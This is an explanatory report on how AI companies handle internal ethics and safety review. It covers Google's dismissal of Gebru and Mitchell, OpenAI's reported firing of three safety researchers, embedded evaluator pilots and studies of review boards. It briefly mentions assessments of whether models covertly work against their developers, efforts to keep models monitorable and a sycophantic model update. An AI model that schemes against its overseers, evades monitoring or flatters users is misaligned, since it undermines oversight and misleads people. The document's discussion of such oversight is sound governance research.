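"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raised concerns about energy use. It cited an estimate that one automated search for the best model design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as an average person causes in 57 years. The paper also warned that people would trust fluent text too readily. It described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability without any reference to meaning. Models have since become far more capable than that name suggests, but the paper's points about data and energy don't depend on that description.

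"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that developers document their training data, collect no more than they can document, and consider the risks before they start building. Google already used language models in its search engine.

### The order to withdraw it

Google's researchers need internal approval before they publish. A manager approved the paper in October 2020, and Gebru and her co-authors submitted it to a conference. In November Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of all Google employees from it.

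Gebru said that Google did not at first explain what was wrong with the paper, and then had a manager read her the criticisms from a confidential document. She replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and agreed to a better process for future work. Otherwise, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's treatment of her and its diversity efforts.

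On 2 December Kacholia rejected the conditions and accepted what she called Gebru's resignation, effective immediately. She wrote that parts of the email to colleagues were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru said that Google had fired her.

Calling Gebru's departure a resignation is generous to Google. She had given the company an ultimatum, which it was entitled to refuse, and had made clear that she was prepared to leave. But she had offered to discuss a departure date, and Google set the date without discussing it with her.

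Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had allowed one day for a review that needed two weeks. He also said they had ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Some of Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice, and that reviewers normally looked for confidential information rather than missing citations.

Dean's scientific criticism had some substance. In 2021 he and other researchers calculated that the 284-tonne estimate was about 88 times too high. That would have been a good reason to ask for a correction, but removing the Google employees' names would have left the number in the paper. The choice Google offered makes more sense if the company was worried about being associated with the conclusions.

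The paper appeared in March 2021 with Gebru credited by name and Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". It included a note that some authors' employer had required them to remove their names.

### Mitchell's dismissal and Google's new rules

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a petition supporting Gebru. Mitchell also criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell's account, alleging that she had copied thousands of files and shared them with outside accounts. Axios reported that she had used software to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru.

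Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules several times, and had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequality and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts may be accurate. If she broke the rules while gathering evidence for her complaint, Google had a reason to discipline her, but that wouldn't show the complaint was wrong.

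Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had that year introduced an extra check for "sensitive topics" that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis. In at least three cases, managers had asked authors not to portray Google's technology negatively.

On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced that it had finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure but did not publish the findings. Dean promised more careful procedures for sensitive departures and more staff to help retain employees. Google also put its responsible AI research under a new leader, Marian Croak. Later that month, Reuters reported that the research division planned to simplify its approval process by midyear, with a questionnaire to identify projects that needed extra scrutiny. The change would give researchers earlier notice of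 a problem, although managers could still stop them from publishing a finding under Google's name.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that the company announced on 1 October 2026 that an investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

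A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered the accusations they had heard.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had allowed to examine internal records of the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it. The letter says that Korbak had tried to follow the policies "as they then stood", and that close contact with the investigators was necessary to build trust.

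Balesni's work on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor required him to talk to people at other companies. According to the letter, he coordinated with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI could check much of this by asking those people, but their support for the project would not prove that they had approved every document he shared.

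An executive had given Wang access to their email so that she could help with recruitment. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox and were not clearly marked. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

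The three also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about designs that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared memo to the board, but OpenAI had never raised this with them.

They ended with three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to let outside safety evaluators work inside the company, and should not use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict evaluators' access.
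- It should preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models. As long as safety depends on monitoring, no leading developer should go ahead with changes that make monitoring harder.
- It should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

### OpenAI's reply and what remains unknown

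OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns.

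The two sides disagree most about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said the researchers had violated "clear policies", while the letter describes policies that were still changing. Both could be right, because a company may clearly ban sharing certain documents but have no settled guidance on what an employee may tell an investigator in conversation.

The importance of the contact with METR is also uncertain. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, implying that this work was part of it. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported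 that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI described its investigation as "thorough" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), but it has not published the findings. Outsiders therefore don't know what information the researchers shared, who received it or which rules they broke. METR could clarify some of this, but it declined to comment. If Wang's only breach was opening an email by accident, dismissing her seems very harsh, but OpenAI says there were others.

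Even proof of a breach would not settle whether OpenAI had retaliated. That depends on how it treats employees who share similar information but have not upset anyone at the company. If it usually warns them, the researchers' suspicion becomes much more plausible, whereas usually dismissing them would support OpenAI's account. Outsiders could read the disputed Google paper and judge the objections for themselves, but they cannot examine the information in OpenAI's case.

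### Why unclear confidentiality rules weaken review

An evaluator who sees only the finished model can test how it behaves but may not learn what happened during training or which warnings staff ignored. Employees know where the relevant records are and can point out questions the evaluator hasn't thought to ask. Informal conversations with them are therefore valuable to the evaluator and hard for the company to control.

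OpenAI has good reasons to want some control over what its safety researchers share with outsiders. A thief could use details of its security to steal a model, and a competitor could copy its training methods. Records of the Hugging Face incident might also contain information about another company's systems. Sharing such material can cause harm even if the researcher means well and the recipient is trustworthy.

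Employees who don't know the limits are likely to share less than the company allows. For example, a researcher might have test records that would help an evaluator and be 95 per cent sure that sharing them is permitted. Being wrong would mean losing a job and shares worth $1 million, so the expected cost of sharing is $50,000. With nothing to gain personally, the researcher may well keep quiet. Asking for permission would remove the risk, but it helps only if someone answers before the evaluator's work ends.

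Uncertainty about what employees may tell outside evaluators can also make a dismissal look like retaliation when it isn't. If OpenAI had given Korbak a written list of what he could discuss with METR, either could now use it to show whether he had broken the rules. California's whistleblower protections are of limited help because they don't clearly cover everyday conversations with an evaluator.

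Researchers at Google and OpenAI made similar requests. At Google, Gebru wanted to know who reviewed papers and by what standard, and the OpenAI researchers wanted written rules for working with outsiders. A company could grant either request without giving its critics a veto or revealing secrets.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, before the dismissals, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic had just made a similar commitment. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for the evaluators' work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. Under these principles, assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

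The day before, the research organisation GovAI had set out a more demanding version in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate problems.

In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and the assessors' announcements describe its terms.

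| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
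| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

This access is valuable because METR can study versions of a model saved during training, and Transluce can read the unedited reasoning of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But it falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more.

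Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI seemed able to talk to its employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts the assessors at Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed for such assessments, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

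Apollo Research can't publish something an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo's assessors establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that staff had skipped a test, the assessors would need to find records of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, the assessors could report the refusal and explain how it limited their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. This right gives OpenAI a reason to refuse sparingly, because readers will see that it refused.

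Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, although outsiders know least about those. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. This is probably the most useful term in the agreement, because it lets an assessor with no power over OpenAI give bad news to people who can halt a release.

The dismissed researchers' fears came partly true. OpenAI kept working with METR, but limited all the assessors' access and scope. The dismissals may not have caused this, because OpenAI had already reserved the right, in its September principles, to request redactions. Mowshowitz thinks the company deserves credit for running a voluntary pilot, but notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a separate agreement, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's promise. He also doubts that Goodfire's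 part counts as independent assessment, since it resembles contract work for OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. Transluce intends to publish what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, which should provide some evidence on access. Transluce and OpenAI have also agreed to plan a broader assessment for early 2027, but have not settled its terms.

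## Studies of when review changes decisions

Most of the disputes described so far became public because someone leaked a document, resigned, sued or testified. Reviewers who quietly get a product changed rarely make the news, and neither do those who raise a concern, lose the argument and move on. Public cases can therefore show how a company overrides its reviewers, but not how often this happens.

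*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. Frimpong argues that a company under competitive pressure can keep its ethics reviewers but give them less and less influence. This fits much of what happened at Google in 2023. However, all four companies compete fiercely and have had public disputes, so the study has no company under less pressure to compare them with. The pattern is plausible, but the study does not show that competition causes it.

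Some researchers have gathered evidence that doesn't depend on a scandal.

### Stanford's condition on research grants

Since 2020, Stanford University has required a review of social risks as a condition of some AI research grants. Research ethics boards generally leave these risks out. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of this review, the Ethics and Society Review, which they designed and ran for grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

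Applicants send a short statement with their grant proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, particular groups and other parts of the world, then explain how they will design the project to reduce them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

HAI judges the proposals on their merits and sends the ones it wants to fund to the review panel. At least two academics read each of these, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel then discusses the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply. This exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. Formally, the panel can only recommend against funding a project, and HAI makes the final decision. But HAI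 withholds the money until the panel has finished, which gives applicants a strong reason to answer its questions.

One team wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the tutors with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity. Another team was developing a stress sensor for workplaces, and the panel worried that employers could use it for surveillance. The panel approved the project on a weaker promise, that the researchers would explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper they published about it.

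The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small "seed" proposals, or 39 per cent of the total. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. The panel eventually supported every project, which could mean that applicants fixed the problems or that the panel was too lenient.

### How much the Stanford review changed

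The organisers surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received replies from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who replied, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their research, rising to 67 per cent among those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, though 37 per cent of those who did not have to revise anything would do so only if HAI required it.

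The sample was small. *Ethics and society review*, the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for the share who said the review had influenced their design. Another 12 projects didn't respond, and if the review had influenced none of them, the share would fall to about 38 per cent.

A review described as influential may also change very little. Of 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a concrete part of their project that they had changed. One of them had rebuilt the main research question around privacy. Six said it was too early in their projects to tell, although they expected the review to matter. Five saw no effect on their design. The last said the panel's questions might have made a difference if they hadn't been about data the researcher had already collected.

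The study had no control group because HAI required everyone to go through the review. Some researchers might have changed their designs anyway, and the organisers did not measure their attitudes beforehand. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a few people had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The study gives good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review and that it sometimes changes a project, but it can't establish how many projects changed because of it.

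The later figures don't resolve that question either, because they include counts of concerns but not of resulting changes. By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024). Bias came up in 80 per cent of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. Stanford's page about the review still relies on the first-year survey.

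The 2024 document describes one case of lasting influence. A team planning an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be realised while writing its statement that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel encouraged the team to do more than it had proposed. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the review for help. This led the organisers to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

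Expanding the review would be difficult. David Magnus, one of its founders, said in Stanford University's *Q&A* that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. With two readers each, 4,000 proposals would need 8,000 readings by academics. A company would also need something to withhold from teams that have not been reviewed, and Bernstein and colleagues suggest making new staff positions depend on a review. This might work at the planning stage, but a team about to launch a finished product has already hired its staff.

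### What authors did after an ethics flag

A stronger test is to compare a project before and after its review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. ICLR reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the conference publishes rejected papers along with their reviews.

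The researchers collected 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. The researchers traced 446 to a later public version and checked whether the authors had changed the part the reviewer had objected to.

| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
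| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 substantive changes included asking participants for consent, removing information that identified people, and adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left these concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the original concern, and the next conference's reviewers might never learn of it.

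This method avoids relying on authors' memories, but it leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have fixed the problem to get in. It also leaves out abandoned projects, where a flag may have its greatest effect. The researchers could not trace 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. If one in ten of these had been abandoned because of the flag (an invented figure), the share of flags with a real effect would rise from 17 to 37 per cent.

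Some of the 76 changes may have had other causes, which would lower the figure. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case leaving the work unchanged was the right response. The researchers invited 25 authors to discuss their reasons, but only three agreed.

Stanford's 58 per cent is the share of people who reported some influence, while ICLR's 17 per cent is the share of papers with a visible change to the research, so the two figures do not show that early review works three times as well. Four of the 16 Stanford interviewees could name a concrete change. That 25 per cent is a closer match for the ICLR measure, and it is not far from the ICLR result.

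The details are stronger evidence for early review than the percentages are. ICLR authors had usually finished their experiments by the time a reviewer objected, and reviewers lost their leverage once the paper was rejected. Nishi and colleagues recommend holding an ethics review before the full paper and requiring authors to confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

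The best-known studies of reviewers inside companies date from before or just after the release of ChatGPT, so they are partly out of date. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 who worked on the fairness or social effects of AI products. Most were recruited through referrals. More than half worked on these issues alone, and 11 did so on top of their official jobs.

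Most staff described their employers as reactive, acting mainly because of bad publicity. Some made use of this by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica [an investigative news organisation] found out about ...?" Product teams measured success in clicks, new users and revenue, which did not measure the harms that reviewers prevented. Reviewers' influence depended heavily on their seniority and personal contacts.

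Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found much the same at technology and consulting companies. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences in 2022. Interviewees generally found product teams friendly, but often heard from them only after the teams had trained a model, when any large change would delay the launch. Those consulted during design had better experiences.

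An intern at one company had to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than limiting it, but he never saw strong enough evidence. OpenAI's testers had a similar problem with the sycophantic update in 2025, when they had only a feeling to weigh against measured user growth. Engineers who agreed to test for fairness asked the ethics staff what score they had to reach, and the staff often had no good answer.

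Reviewers had no authority to require changes, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another identified the most influential person on a team and made sure they were in the room. Reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, could undo this work by moving the people a reviewer had won over.

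Interviews like these can explain well how a reviewer's concern gets lost before a launch, but they can't show how often it happens, because the people who agree to talk may be unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with the worst experiences may have been either the least free or the most eager to describe them. The interviewees were also judging their own influence, and a product manager who had followed their advice might remember coming up with the idea independently.

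Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of people who audit algorithms had made at least one recommendation that nobody implemented. This is the share of auditors, not the share of recommendations that companies ignored. An auditor who made 50 recommendations and saw 49 adopted would still count towards the 80 per cent.

### What newer research confirms

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that some of what earlier studies described has changed. Staff are more aware of the risks of AI, responsible AI work has become more professional and routine, and companies use guidelines and testing tools more. The people who do this work are probably less likely to be lone volunteers than they were in 2019.

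The complaints about support are less out of date. Practitioners still lack training and consistent backing from their organisations, and the tools often don't suit the product or the way its developers work. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft Research, so they know the field well, but their employer has an interest in how the field is seen. Their conclusion is mixed enough that bias is not a serious worry.

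Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. A company could run another by randomly assigning 200 ordinary product features to two equal groups, one reviewed at the planning stage and the other just before launch. If reviewers got design changes in 40 of the first group and 15 of the second, timing would almost certainly be part of the reason. This would directly test the most common claim in the interviews.

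Such a trial would be much less useful for the highest-stakes decisions. A developer releases only a few major models a year, too few for a meaningful comparison, and it could hardly postpone the review of a dangerous one for an experiment. There is also little research on these decisions. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, much less is known about how developers decide to use a model internally than about how they release one.

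### Evidence on the design of ethics boards

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an AI ethics board into five questions: what it is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. They list options for each question and reason about how those options would affect risk. Studies of review provide some support for a few of these choices and almost none for others.

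| Design choice | Relevant evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities, including when the board is consulted | Company staff reported better results from early review; ICLR authors rarely changed finished work | Fairly consistent, but no direct test |
| Legal form | Individual cases only | Very weak |
| Membership | Some ICLR authors dismissed reviewers who seemed to misunderstand their work | A few interviews |
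| Binding power | Stanford applicants had to answer before they got their money; ICLR authors dropped concessions once reviewers lost their leverage | Suggestive |
| Money and information | Company staff lacked funds for new data and lost contacts in reorganisations | Self-reported |

When Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, several groups of participants wanted people at many levels of a company to be able to veto an AI system. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, so their views are better evidence of what reviewers want than of what works. Stanford's panel had no veto and still got answers from every applicant it sent back. A review body may be able to achieve a lot without a veto, as long as people need something from it before they can proceed.

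Nobody appears to have compared similar companies whose boards differ in only one of these respects. Axon's board, for example, had outside members, early access to products and no veto, so the effect of any one feature can't be isolated from its record. Even with a large comparison, it would be hard to establish cause and effect, because a company that gives its board a veto may be more cautious to begin with and might have dropped the same products without one.

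### Scoring the written frameworks

Other researchers grade what companies promise in their safety frameworks. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* appeared in September 2024, only four companies had published a framework, and another 13 had promised at the Seoul summit that May to write one. Twelve frameworks had been published by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores them against weighted criteria.

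The choice of weights can change which company ranks first. Suppose one company scores 80 per cent for its thresholds and 20 per cent for its governance, and another scores 40 and 60. With equal weights, they tie at 50. If thresholds count for 60 per cent of the total, the first company wins by 56 to 48. If governance counts for 60 per cent, the second wins by 52 to 44. Standards for managing the risks of advanced AI are still immature, so experts can reasonably disagree about the weights. The scores for individual criteria are therefore more informative than the overall ranking.

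A low governance score can show that a framework never names who may stop a release, which matters because reviewers need a rule they can point to. Scoring successive versions of a framework by the same criteria can show whether a company has weakened its promises. But the scores don't measure what the company does. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview although its policy had no threshold for hacking, so an assessor grading the text would have given it no credit for that decision. OpenAI's rule on safeguards for models with High hacking ability might have scored well until the company explained that it meant something narrower.

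Scores could also change how companies write their safety frameworks. The December 2025 assessment is partly meant to encourage improvement, but a company can raise its score by adding a sentence even if its staff never read it. California's law, by contrast, may discourage precise promises.

Assessors could learn more by checking each promise in a framework against the company's next few releases. They could already do this for promises to publish test results. To check promises about who reviews a model and what happens to the reviewers' advice, they would need the reviewers' recommendations, which companies almost never publish.
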